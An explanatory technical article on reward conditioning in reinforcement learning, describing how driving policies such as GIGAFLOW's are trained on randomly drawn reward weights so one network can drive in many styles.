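# Reward conditioning in reinforcement learning: one driving policy for many reward weights

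## Reward terms, weights and why one would vary them

Reward conditioning trains one neural network to act well under many versions of a reward function. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward function scores its behaviour. For a simulated car, the function usually scores several things (reaching the destination, hitting nothing, not jolting the passengers), multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Designers normally fix those weights before training. Under reward conditioning, they repeatedly draw the weights at random during training and feed them to the network together with its view of the road. After training, a user can change how the car drives by entering different reward weights.

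Most recent work on the method concerns driving, and much of it goes back to GIGAFLOW, a simulator from Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* to train a single network over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without recordings of human drivers.

### Policy, return, critic and self-play

The policy is the network that chooses the agent's actions. It takes in what the agent can observe and outputs a probability for each available action. A GIGAFLOW car observes its own speed and steering angle, the nearby lanes and road edges, other vehicles and traffic lights. It has twelve actions, each of which combines a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration. An episode is one run of the simulation, which GIGAFLOW caps at 1,200 steps of 0.3 seconds, or six minutes.

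The policy can receive a reward at every step, and training aims to maximize the discounted return over the whole episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. GIGAFLOW uses γ = 0.999, so a reward about three and a half minutes away counts half as much as an immediate one. The reward for an arrival much later can therefore justify braking now.

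A second network, the critic, is used only during training. It estimates the return that an agent can expect from its current situation. The training algorithm makes an action more probable if it leads to a higher return than the critic estimated, and less probable if it leads to a lower one. Most of the driving systems use proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the training algorithm. PPO's clipping rule removes the gain from changing an action's probability too much in one round of updates, which keeps a few lucky outcomes from ruining a policy that already works.

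In self-play, copies of the same policy also drive all the other cars in the simulation, up to 150 agents in one GIGAFLOW world, so the traffic changes as the policy improves. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) attribute the appeal of self-play to this changing traffic, which produces dangerous encounters that are very rare in logs of human driving.

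### What a driving reward contains

The reward at each step is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ, in which each r is a reward term and each w its weight. GIGAFLOW's terms are typical:

| Term | What the agent earns or pays |
|---|---|
| Goal | Earns 1 for coming close enough to a waypoint, or to the destination at low speed |
| Collision | Pays for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, and more at higher speed |
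| Off-road | Pays for leaving the road |
| Comfort | Pays for exceeding limits on acceleration and on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) |
| Lane alignment | Pays for heading against the lane's direction; earns a little for staying parallel to it |
| Lane centring | Pays more the further it strays from the middle of the lane, or from a preferred line to one side |
| Red light | Pays for crossing a stop line on red |
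| Reversing | Pays a little for every step in reverse |
| Forward motion | Earns a little while moving along the lane at more than 2.5 m/s |
| Time | Pays a very small amount per step, except when standing still |

Reaching a goal waypoint always gives a reward of 1, so the weights on one-off penalties can be compared directly with that reward. With a red-light weight of 0.5, two violations cancel the reward for one waypoint. The collision penalty also depends on speed. It is the weight plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second, so a crash at 10 m/s incurs a penalty of 1 even when the collision weight is zero.

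The red-light weight can determine whether a car waits at a red light. Suppose the light will stay red for ten seconds, the longest red phase in GIGAFLOW's training, and a waypoint lies just across the junction. Waiting delays the reward by 33 steps and so discounts it from 1 to about 0.97, a loss of 0.03. Crossing on red incurs a penalty equal to the red-light weight. Leaving the smaller terms aside, a car does better to wait if its weight is 0.5, but to go if its weight is 0.01 and nothing is coming. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept the red phases short because, under long ones, discounting could make it better to jump the light even at a substantial weight.

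### One set of weights, one driver

A designer who fixes the weights therefore fixes a driving style, and it is often unclear which style to choose. Benchmarks score driving differently. As Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out, the score in CARLA, a driving simulator with set test routes, deducts nearly as much for running a red light as for hitting another vehicle. The score in nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded traffic, ignores red lights, penalizes hard braking and strongly rewards progress. Preferences also change after training. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) note that when fuel becomes more expensive, a faster journey may no longer be worth the extra consumption.

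With a fixed reward, the designer has to guess the weights, train a policy, watch the result, and train again after every adjustment. A full GIGAFLOW run takes 1,900 GPU-hours, a little under ten days on a machine with eight GPUs. An exhaustive search over three values for each of ten weights would take 59,049 runs, so hand-tuning covers only a small part of the possibilities. Another option is to use so few reward terms that there is little to tune. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with reward terms only for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. This needed almost no tuning, but the policy learned nothing about comfort or keeping to the lane.

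A policy trained on only one set of weights does not work well when the weights are changed after training. Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, tested this in the shooting game Doom, where an agent in a maze fought monsters and collected supplies. They trained one network with fixed weights of 0.5 on ammunition, 0.5 on health and 1 on kills, and it made 33.6 kills per episode with those weights. When they then put all the weight on health, it ended its episodes with an average health of 2.7. A second network, trained with new weights drawn between 0 and 1 for each episode, ended with an average health of 77.8 in the same test and still made 31.5 kills per episode with the original weights.

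The range from which the training weights were drawn also mattered. When the task was to save ammunition and health and *avoid* kills, which calls for a negative weight, the second network ended with a health of 4.4. A third network, trained with weights between −1 and 1, reached 83.6, but the wider range lowered its kills on the original task to 28.9. Flexibility reduced performance only modestly in this game, but the game has three weights, and a driving reward has three or four times as many.

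In reward conditioning, the training program draws a set of weights for every agent at the start of each episode, scores that agent with them, and gives the policy the same numbers as extra inputs. Hard braking is penalized heavily in episodes where the comfort weight is high and very little where it is close to zero, so the policy can get more reward by driving differently in the two cases. After training, a user can adjust the driving style by changing these inputs, which are called the conditioning vector. Distelzweig and colleagues obtained an aggressive, a normal and a cautious driver from one network by changing ten numbers, without further training.

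In self-play, randomizing the weights also exposes the policy to different kinds of drivers. Each car has its own weights, which no other car can observe, so the policy has to cope with neighbours whose priorities it does not know. Sisask and colleagues (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, randomize the weights in order to fill the simulation with a varied set of drivers.

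### How it differs from goal and return conditioning

Goal conditioning also steers a policy through an extra input, in this case a destination. GIGAFLOW cars receive both a goal and reward weights, so the same car in the same spot takes different routes to different goals, and its path to any one goal varies with the weights. *CounterPlay* (2026), a method for improving a trained driving policy, keeps the two kinds of input strictly separate. It replays a scene with new style weights but the same goal, required closeness, permitted arrival speed and deadline. GIGAFLOW separates them less cleanly, because the distance at which a waypoint counts as reached is one of its random reward parameters. If that distance is large, a car can pass the waypoint without leaving its lane, whereas a small distance would force it to change lanes.

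In return conditioning, the input is a desired total reward. The best-known example is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). They took logged runs of varying quality, labelled each step with the reward still to come in that run, and trained a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) to predict the action from that label and the recent history. At test time, the user enters a target, such as an expert's return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the agent earns it.

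According to *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), a network conditioned on a target return should ideally also represent a family of policies, one for each target. But the target only sets how well the policy should score on one fixed reward function. A driver who arrives late but smoothly can earn the same total as one who arrives early after some hard braking, and a target return does not distinguish them. There is also little reason to ask for less than the best. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the initial target above the highest return that is theoretically possible. Changing the reward weights changes the reward function itself, so a user can ask for the best cautious driving or the best aggressive driving.

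### Where the idea came from

Networks that take their objective as an input predate the driving work. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) extended the value function, the quantity that a critic estimates. A value function had usually served one goal, but the paper's version, written V(s, g), took both the state s and the goal g as inputs, so that what the network learned about one goal could help with another. In a grid maze of four rooms, a network trained on goals in three rooms could guide an agent to goals in the fourth. The paper defined a goal broadly enough to include a vector that describes an arbitrary reward function, and in that sense reward conditioning is a special case of its method, although its experiments mostly used places as goals.

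Dosovitskiy and Koltun used the weights themselves as input and drew them at random for each episode. In place of a critic, they trained a network to predict how ammunition, health and kills would change over the next 32 steps for every possible action. The agent took the action whose predicted changes had the highest weighted sum. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite this paper when they write that the parameters of a GIGAFLOW policy can change at test time without additional training. Koltun co-wrote both papers.

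Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the reward is kept as a list of separate quantities, arrived at a similar design. The conditioned network of Abels and colleagues receives the weights and estimates a separate return for each objective. In their test problem, a cart digs up two kinds of ore, sells them and burns fuel, and the weights are the current prices. Prices changed while the agent was still learning, and a network trained only on current prices would lose its ability to act on earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore used each training example twice, with the current weights and with a set the agent had met earlier. A later survey, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), describes the result as many policies in a single structure, where only the weights need to be selected.

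The cart problem also shows that the best behaviour can change abruptly as the weights vary. Prices vary continuously, but in the default version the space of prices divides into seven regions, each with its own best plan. The best plan changes only when the prices cross from one region into another, and it may then be best for the cart to head for the other ore or to collect nothing.

GIGAFLOW combined self-play on a very large scale with random weights visible to the policy, and several driving projects adopted this scheme in 2026. They differ considerably in how much of the reward they vary. *CoPark* (2026), which trains cars to park among other moving cars, has two random weights, one for the goal terms and one for the collision terms. *Pictura* (2026), where the policy drives from camera-like views, sums eleven terms and fixes only the weights on speed and time, but its pedestrians respond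 only to goals and collisions. *TerraTransfer* (2026) also gives each agent new weights in every episode. Rowe and colleagues train a small policy with random weights on exact positions and map lines, then use it to teach a larger network that works from images.

These adaptations may not match the original term for term. Sisask and colleagues rebuilt the reward from the published description, but they found conflicting statements in it about the reward at stop lines and could not be fully sure they had reproduced that part.

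## What a policy conditioned on reward weights is trained to do

However many reward terms a project varies, the training objective has the same form. Let w be the list of weights, rₜ the list of reward terms at step t, and w·rₜ their weighted sum, which is the reward that the agent receives at that step. Training searches for the network parameters θ that maximize

J(θ) = E[ w·r₀ + γ w·r₁ + γ² w·r₂ + … ]

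The expectation E averages over the weights, which are drawn from the distribution p(w), and over everything that can happen in an episode once the policy has received those weights, including the moves of other cars and the policy's own random choices. If w is fixed, only the average over episodes remains, and the objective is that of ordinary reinforcement learning. *You Only Train Once*, by Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, applies the same idea to networks that compress or generate images. It trains one model on a distribution of loss functions instead of a separate model for each loss.

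Because the reward is a weighted sum, weighting the terms at every step and then adding up the steps gives the same result as adding up each term separately and then weighting the totals. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses this fact to turn a problem with several objectives and known weights into a single-objective one. If V(π) is the list of a policy π's expected discounted returns, one for each reward term, then the policy's expected return under the weights w is w·V(π). Two policies with the same list therefore score the same under any weights.

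### An ideal network and a finite one

The average return over reward weights is highest when the return is highest at every w. A network that could represent any function of the observations and the weights could be optimal at every w in the support of p, meaning every setting the distribution can produce, because its behaviour at one setting would not limit its behaviour at another. Its optimal behaviour at each of these settings would not depend on how likely the setting is. The objective does not constrain behaviour outside the support.

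A real network has a finite number of parameters (about three million in GIGAFLOW's policy), and all settings share them. An update that improves the cautious drivers also changes how the aggressive ones drive. Training maximizes only the average over settings, so it favors an update that loses 0.1 at one setting and gains 0.2 at another that is equally probable. The network therefore does best at settings that come up often and at settings where a lot of reward can be gained or lost.

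*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar effect in tasks with several phases. Separate networks for the phases had an advantage over one shared network, but the advantage disappeared when one phase carried a dominant reward weight. According to the paper, the shared network then prioritized that phase and no longer had to balance competing objectives.

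Training one policy for many weights can also sacrifice very little performance. Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, trained a traffic light controller whose input includes a weight between 0 and 1 on bus delay, with the remainder on the delay of all vehicles. They compared it with eleven specialists, each trained at one fixed weight. Their main measure was hypervolume, which grows as a set of controllers covers more of the possible trade-offs. The single controller reached 83.7%, 89.6% and 96.1% at three intersections, and the specialists reached 83.1%, 88.6% and 95.7%. The single controller used a different learning algorithm and a deeper network, so this is not a clean test of capacity. The problem also has only two objectives, whereas a driving reward has around ten.

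### Multiplying all the weights

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number c multiplies every policy's score by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Only the ratios between weights matter, which is why *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* can require the weights to add up to 1 without changing which policy is best.

Doubling all of GIGAFLOW's random weights can change the best policy, because the goal reward, the small terms for forward motion and time, and the speed-dependent part of the collision penalty stay fixed. Reaching the goal then becomes less valuable relative to the randomly weighted terms.

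For a finite network, the overall scale of the reward weights matters even when none of them is fixed. An agent whose reward weights are all ten times larger contributes ten times as much to the average J(θ), so training will favour it over the others. This doesn't change the best policy for each setting, but it does change the compromise the network makes between settings.

### Blending two sets of weights

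Let V*(w) be the best return that any policy can achieve under the weights w. This function is convex, meaning that its value at a blend of two settings is never higher than the same blend of its values at the two settings. Any policy's return at the 50:50 blend of w and w′ is the average of its returns at w and w′. Those returns are at most V*(w) and V*(w′), so no policy's return at the blend can exceed the average of V*(w) and V*(w′). The same argument works for any other proportion.

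Suppose there are only two ways to drive. The fast driver has returns of 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, and the smooth driver has 0 for speed and 10 for comfort. If the speed weight is a and the comfort weight is 1 − a, the fast driver scores 10a and the smooth driver scores 10 − 10a. The best achievable score is 10 when a is 0 or 1 and falls to 5 when a is 0.5, so a user with mixed priorities gets a lower score than a user who cares about only one thing.

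The graph of the best score against a consists of two straight lines that meet at a = 0.5. With more drivers to choose from, the graph has more straight pieces. One driver is best along each piece, and the best driver changes at each corner. The critic of a conditioned policy has to learn a surface of this kind, with one dimension for every weight.

### Raising one weight

A user who raises the comfort weight expects a more comfortable ride. For the best policies, raising one weight while keeping the others fixed never lowers the return on the corresponding reward term.

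Let V be the list of returns of a policy that is best for w, and V′ the list for a policy that is best for w′. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own weights, which gives two inequalities:

w·V − w·V′ ≥ 0

w′·V′ − w′·V ≥ 0

Adding them gives

(w′ − w)·(V′ − V) ≥ 0

If w′ is w with weight i increased by δ > 0, every other term in this product is zero, leaving δ(V′ᵢ − Vᵢ) ≥ 0. So V′ᵢ is at least as large as Vᵢ.

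The return on a penalty term is negative, so a higher return means less of the penalized behaviour. When GIGAFLOW's collision weight goes up, the best policy's discounted number of collisions stays the same or falls. Postponing a collision also lowers this number, because discounting makes a late collision count for less than an early one. Crashes could become fewer but faster, since the speed-dependent part of the penalty is a separate, fixed term. The result also doesn't determine how the other terms, such as comfort or progress, change.

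The two inequalities also limit how much reward is lost by driving with the wrong weights. Their left-hand sides are the losses from using each policy under the other's weights, and these losses add up to (w′ − w)·(V′ − V). When w and w′ are close, this product is small, and so are both losses. At a speed weight of 0.52, for example, the smooth driver scores 4.8 and the fast driver 5.2, so picking the wrong one loses only 0.4, even though the two drive in opposite ways. A network that blurs such a switch loses almost no reward, so training does little to make it place the switch exactly.

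### When raising a weight can backfire

The result no longer applies to a single term when several weights change at once. The fast and smooth drivers show this if the weights need not add up to 1. With a weight of 1 on speed and 2 on comfort, the smooth driver scores 20 and the fast driver 10. If the weights rise to 4 and 3, the fast driver scores 40 and the smooth driver 30. The return on comfort therefore falls from 10 to 0 even though its weight went up. A profile that changes ten weights together can likewise lower the return on any term whose weight it raises.

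The proof also assumes that both policies face the same surroundings. Other cars may react to the tested car, as long as they follow the same rule in both cases. In self-play, the other cars run copies of the policy, so they change when it changes. If every car has a higher collision weight, every car may brake more readily and so meet more sudden stops ahead, and the proof does not rule out more collisions. The proof does cover changing one car's weights after training while all the other cars keep the same policy and weights.

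Some inputs, such as a preferred speed, would change what a reward term measures, whereas a weight changes only how much the term counts. GIGAFLOW has two such inputs, the distance at which a waypoint counts as reached and the preferred position within the lane. In an analysis by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, these two conditioning parameters best explained the differences between the paths the cars took. A third parameter, for driving against traffic at speed, is multiplied by the lane-alignment weight. Raising that weight therefore raises the penalties for both poor alignment and driving against traffic, and the result applies only to their combined return.

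Finally, training may not find the best policy. At a New York intersection, Adam and Schmidtner's specialist for a bus weight of 0.5 delayed non-bus traffic by an average of 17.4 seconds, while their specialist for 0.7 delayed it by 12.2 seconds. Raising the bus weight should not reduce the delay for other traffic. Delay per vehicle is not exactly the quantity in the reward, but a gap this large suggests that the specialist at 0.5 had not found the best policy for its own weight. At the same intersection, the conditioned controller's delays changed as expected. As the bus weight rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, bus delay fell from 16.6 to 14.0 to 11.3 seconds and non-bus delay rose from 10.1 to 10.9 to 12.3 seconds. At a Chicago intersection, its bus delay rose from 30.7 to 32.9 seconds between weights of 0.5 and 0.7, but this increase was much smaller than the spread between test runs.

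### Drivers that no weights select

A third, moderate driver with returns of 4 for speed and 4 for comfort scores 4 at every speed weight a, because the two weights add up to 1. The better of the two extreme drivers always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the moderate driver the best. A perfectly trained policy would therefore never drive that way.

With returns of 6 for both speed and comfort, the moderate driver scores 6 at every weighting. It beats the fast driver when 10a is below 6 and the smooth driver when 10 − 10a is below 6, so it wins for speed weights between 0.4 and 0.6. In a plot of comfort against speed, a straight line connects the two extreme drivers. A compromise below that line never has the highest score, one on the line can at best tie with both extremes, and only one above it can beat them both.

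*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives a similar example of a company that mines two minerals. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has small quantities of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two kinds of client. No prices for the two minerals would make that site the most profitable, so a weighted sum of the quantities cannot represent this preference.

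Whether anything is lost depends on whether the car may choose randomly between policies. A car that flips a coin before each trip and then drives either fast or smoothly has average returns of 5 and 5, which are both better than 4 and 4. The survey proves that in discounted problems without a time limit, for any policy, some mixture of the policies that weights can select is at least as good on every term. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that when costs are averaged over time, a mixture needs no more deterministic policies than there are objectives.

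A passenger may still object to the coin-flipping car because half of its trips are rough and the other half are slow. Someone who prefers 4 and 4 on every trip cares about the result of each trip as well as the long-run average. This distinction doesn't affect which policy is best under a weighted sum. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that with a non-linear formula, the best policy can depend on whether one applies the formula to expected returns, to the return of each episode or to the reward at each step.

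Weights cannot reliably produce the coin-flipping car either. At a speed weight of exactly 0.5, the fast driver, the smooth driver and every mixture of the two all score 5, so the objective does not distinguish between them. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) describes the general problem. Maximising a weighted sum tends to select corners of the set of achievable returns, but at a tie a whole edge or face of that set can be optimal. The target is then ambiguous, and the solution can jump as the weights change. In the experiments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), many weights led to solutions already found with earlier weights.

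One remedy is to change the formula to the Tchebycheff score, which is the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, here 10 and 10. With weights of 0.5 each, the largest shortfall is 5 for either extreme driver and 3 for the moderate driver with returns of 4 and 4, so the moderate driver ranks best of the three. But such scores do not add up over time. Suppose the ideal point is 3 and 3, and an agent receives rewards of 0 and 3 at one step and 3 and 0 at the next. Its total has no shortfall, yet each step has a weighted shortfall of 1.5. An algorithm such as PPO, which adds up one reward number per step, cannot use the score without modification.

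Kubo and colleagues developed a training method for a smoothed version of this score. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that each preference has exactly one best list of returns, and that this list changes continuously with the preference as long as no weight gets too close to zero. A neural-network version had the best average hypervolume rank among recent methods on eight benchmark tasks. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), the smoothed score handled trade-offs of this shape better than weighted sums did, but it still had trouble when the set of good solutions had gaps.

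Driving projects have largely kept the weighted sum and put the non-linear parts inside the terms. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends this choice by arguing, as Ng and Russell (2000) did, that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and the terms can capture whatever is not linear. GIGAFLOW's comfort term, which has fixed limits, is an example. With such a term, the moderate driver might lose very little comfort and score 4 for speed and 9 for comfort. It would then have the highest weighted sum for speed weights between 0.2 and 0.6. If no weights produce the style a designer wants, the designer may therefore need to redefine a term.

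### When it pays to run a red light

A car is waiting at a red light, 20 steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, and the light will stay red for another 30 steps. If the car goes now, it immediately receives a penalty of w, the red-light weight, and reaches the goal after 20 steps, for a return of 0.99²⁰ − w, or about 0.82 − w. If it waits, it reaches the goal after 50 steps, for a return of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Running the light gives the higher return when w is below about 0.21.

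If the light stays red for 100 steps, the return from waiting is only 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.30, so running the light gives a higher return when w is below about 0.52. A car with a weight of 0.4 should therefore wait at the shorter light and run the longer one.

As the weight rises, the best policy switches abruptly from running the red light to waiting. With the 30-step wait, it runs the light at every weight up to 0.21 and waits at every weight above that. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.23 therefore reverses the behaviour at this light, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 should change nothing. The effect looks smoother across a whole city because each junction has its own threshold, which depends on how long the light stays red and how much reward lies ahead.

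In general, waiting n steps delays all future reward by n steps. Ignoring differences in the smaller terms, running the light gives a higher return when the weight is below (1 − γⁿ) times the value of the reward still ahead. GIGAFLOW's discount factor of 0.999 is much closer to 1, so a short wait reduces that value only slightly. But a car can have up to three waypoints and a destination ahead, each worth 1. The table gives the thresholds for one and for four rewards, assuming for simplicity that they all lie just beyond the light.

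| Remaining red phase | Steps | Threshold with one goal reward ahead | Threshold with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 33 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 1 minute | 200 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2 minutes | 400 | 0.33 | 1.32 |

GIGAFLOW draws the red-light weight between 0 and 1. With two-minute lights, even a car with the highest weight could gain by running the light if it had four rewards close ahead. The ten-second cap on red phases means that, with the same reward function, only a car with a weight below about 0.13 would gain by running the light in that situation.

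The benchmarks still include longer lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their cars cope with them, and attribute this to the policy being reactive. The policy is a feed-forward network with no memory of earlier steps, so it has no record of how long it has waited. A car that keeps waiting at a two-minute red light may be giving up return under its own reward function, but it is driving as its designers intended.

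### Successor features

A weighted reward also allows an approach in which no network has to learn a new policy for every w. *It's a matter of timescale* credits it to Barreto and colleagues (2017). The approach is to train a limited number of policies and learn the successor features of each one. These are a list of numbers, ψ(s, a), giving the expected discounted total of each reward term after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The list is much like V(π), but for a particular state and action. As *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) explains, the value of that action under any weights is ψ(s, a)·w, so when the weights change, the program only has to multiply and add.

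To act under new weights, the program computes these values for every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) describes this step, which is called generalized policy improvement. If the estimates are exact, the program performs at least as well as the best stored policy, and it can do better because it can follow different policies in different states.

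The method can also miss the best policy if the library doesn't contain it. Suppose the library contains the fast driver and the smooth driver but not the moderate driver, whose returns are 6 and 6. At equal weights, the method guarantees a score of at least 5, while the moderate driver would score 6. The method may reach 6 by switching between the stored drivers during the drive, but this isn't guaranteed.

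Reward conditioning avoids the library by training at many weights directly, but it loses the guarantee, since nothing ensures that the network drives at least as well at new weights as at weights it has learned well. Some methods combine the two ideas. The traffic-light controller of Adam and Schmidtner receives the weights as an input and also estimates a separate return for each objective, then takes the action with the highest weighted sum. GIGAFLOW's critic outputs a single number for the weights it receives, so it has no separate returns to reweight.

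## How the training works, step by step

GIGAFLOW's training alternates between driving and learning. The cars drive for 128 steps, about 38 seconds of simulated time, and the program then updates the policy and the critic from what happened. In outline, one iteration looks like this:

```
repeat 128 times:
    for every agent i:
        if a new episode begins:
            draw reward weights w[i], vehicle properties d[i], goals g[i]
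        o[i] = agent i's view of the road, plus w[i] (rescaled), d[i], g[i]
        a[i] = action drawn from policy(o[i])
    move every vehicle by one step
    for every agent i:
        reward[i] = sum of reward terms, weighted by w[i]

pool the experience of all agents
advantage = how much better each action turned out than the critic estimated
discard samples whose advantage is close to zero
update policy and critic with PPO
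```

### Drawing weights and collecting experience

An agent keeps the same reward weights for a whole episode, which can last about ten training iterations, while the policy that drives it changes after every iteration.

The reward uses the weights as drawn, but the networks receive a rescaled version. Distelzweig and colleagues map each weight's training range onto the interval from −1 to 1:

input = 2 × (weight − lowest) / (highest − lowest) − 1

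Without this step, the input for the collision weight could vary by 3, while the input for the lane-centring weight could vary by less than 0.01. An untrained network would barely respond to the lane-centring weight.

During training, a GIGAFLOW car observes the position, heading, speed and size of up to 20 nearby vehicles, but not their reward weights, goals or current acceleration. Its policy has no memory, so it cannot infer another car's reward weights from what that car did a few seconds earlier. The network of Distelzweig and colleagues contains an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, so it could in principle make that inference.

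After the 128 steps, the program pools the experience of all agents. GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 worlds with 1 to 150 agents each, so one iteration yields roughly 370 million samples. Because every agent uses the same network, the computer can calculate all their actions in large batches.

The pool excludes cars that GIGAFLOW deliberately makes unreliable, so the policy does not train on their trajectories. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues sometimes prevent up to 5% of agents from observing other vehicles and make up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The other cars still have to cope with these unreliable cars.

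PPO then compares the new policy with the one that collected the data. For an action a taken after observation o, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let  be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) Â)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. If an action turned out better than expected, raising its probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. The observation includes the agent's weights, so the update makes the action more likely for a car with those weights in that situation. Its effect on cars with other weights depends on what the network has learned to treat alike.

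### Why the critic needs the weights

The critic has to estimate a return, and the return depends on the weights. A car that is about to crash can expect a large penalty if its collision weight is 3 and a much smaller one if it is 0. The critic's estimate enters the advantage through the one-step error

δₜ = w·rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁, w) − V(oₜ, w)

This is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, minus the estimate for the current one. GIGAFLOW combines these errors over many steps:

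Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, the factor γλ is about 0.949, so the weight on later errors halves every 13 steps, or roughly four seconds. A reward ten seconds away directly contributes less than a fifth of its size to the sum, and the rest has to come from the critic's estimates.

Suppose a car can overtake a slow lorry by entering the oncoming lane. Overtaking carries a 10% risk of a crash about ten seconds later, while staying behind reduces the car's reward by 0.2 because goal rewards arrive later. Half the cars have a collision weight of 3 and half have a weight of 0. Ignoring the part of the collision penalty that depends on speed, the average penalty for overtaking is 0.3 for cars with a weight of 3 and zero for the others, so only the cars with a weight of 0 should overtake.

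A critic that receives the weights can learn both values, while one without them would have to give a single estimate for both kinds of car. If both enter the oncoming lane equally often, that estimate would put the expected penalty for overtaking at 0.15, less than the penalty for waiting, so it would encourage the cautious cars to overtake as well. The penalties that cars actually receive would correct part of this error, but only weakly, because the crash is so far away.

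If the policy itself did not receive the weights, two cars in the same situation would have to use the same action probabilities, however different their rewards were. Let V(π) again be the policy's list of returns, one for each reward term, and let w̄ be the average weights. Provided that the weights affect only the reward and the other cars' behaviour is held fixed, the average score of such a policy is

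E[w·V(π)] = w̄·V(π)

The best policy without access to the weights is therefore the one that is best for the average weights. For such a policy, randomizing the weights would make the training signal noisier without making the driving more varied.

GIGAFLOW gives the conditioning vector to both the policy and the critic, which are separate networks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that sharing no parameters between the two made policies more robust and more decisive in choosing actions. Distelzweig and colleagues use one network with two outputs, as does *Pictura*, so the critic receives the same inputs as the policy.

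### Telling the policy about its own vehicle

GIGAFLOW also randomly samples each agent's length, width, maximum speed, maximum acceleration and response to throttle and steering, and includes them in that agent's observation. The smallest agents have the footprint of a pedestrian, and the largest are seven metres long. At test time, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues represent a longer vehicle as several boxes, such as one for a lorry's cab and one for its trailer.

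These inputs change the driving even when the weights stay the same. In tests that varied only the vehicle's dimensions, a narrow vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one needed a three-point turn. A user can also enter a false size. For their long test drives, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues entered each car as 10 cm larger on every side than it was, which should make it leave more room.

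Vehicle properties change the effect of the agent's actions. To choose the best action, the policy therefore needs these properties as inputs, just like the reward weights and the goal radius (the distance at which a waypoint counts as reached).

Showing the policy a vehicle property lets it learn a different response for each value. If the property is hidden, the policy has to learn one response that works reasonably well for every value the vehicle might have. Hiding the property can lower the best achievable average return in training and can't raise it, but it is useful when nobody will know the correct value after training.

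Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu, hide three properties from the driving policy. They vary the grip between tyres and road by up to 30% in either direction, and multiply every steering and acceleration command by separate random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. A command for 10 degrees of steering may therefore produce anywhere from 9 to 11. Because the policy can't observe the factor, it can't adjust the command in advance and has to correct the car's course at the next step, after the car starts to drift.

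The two random factors were crucial when Sisask and colleagues moved their policies to CARLA, where vehicles respond to commands in a more complicated way. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. Showing the policy the steering factor would have helped little, because no single value that a user could enter would have described a CARLA vehicle.

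GIGAFLOW combines the two approaches. Each agent observes its own throttle and steering factors, but not the random noise added to its vehicle's movement.

### Three ways to feed in the weights

GIGAFLOW's policy first processes each kind of information with its own small network. The number of nearby vehicles, lane points, road edges and stop lines varies, so the policy encodes each item separately and keeps the largest value of each feature across the set (max pooling). Another small network encodes the conditioning vector. The policy then concatenates the results into one list and passes it through three layers of 1,024 units to obtain the action probabilities.

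BehaviorBench, the test suite of Distelzweig and colleagues, uses a closely related design. Its ordinary network has three encoders, for the agent's own state, the road and the other vehicles. The conditioned version adds a fourth encoder for the reward weights and widens the next layer to accept its output. This raises the number of parameters from 614,000 to 635,000, a little over 3%. The rest of the network, including the LSTM, is unchanged. Because the reward weights enter before the LSTM, they can also affect what it carries forward from one step to the next.

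Other projects vary this arrangement slightly. *Pictura* encodes the reward settings together with three upcoming waypoints, which produces 64 of the 384 numbers that enter its main network. *TerraTransfer* adds the weights to the agent's description of its own state, without a separate encoder.

With concatenation, the encoders for the road and the other vehicles do not receive the reward weights. They produce the same summary of the traffic for an aggressive driver as for a cautious one, and only the later layers can treat that summary differently. The summary therefore has to retain whatever any of the drivers might need. For example, a distant car closing in fast may matter only to a very cautious driver, but the encoders process it before the reward weights enter the network.

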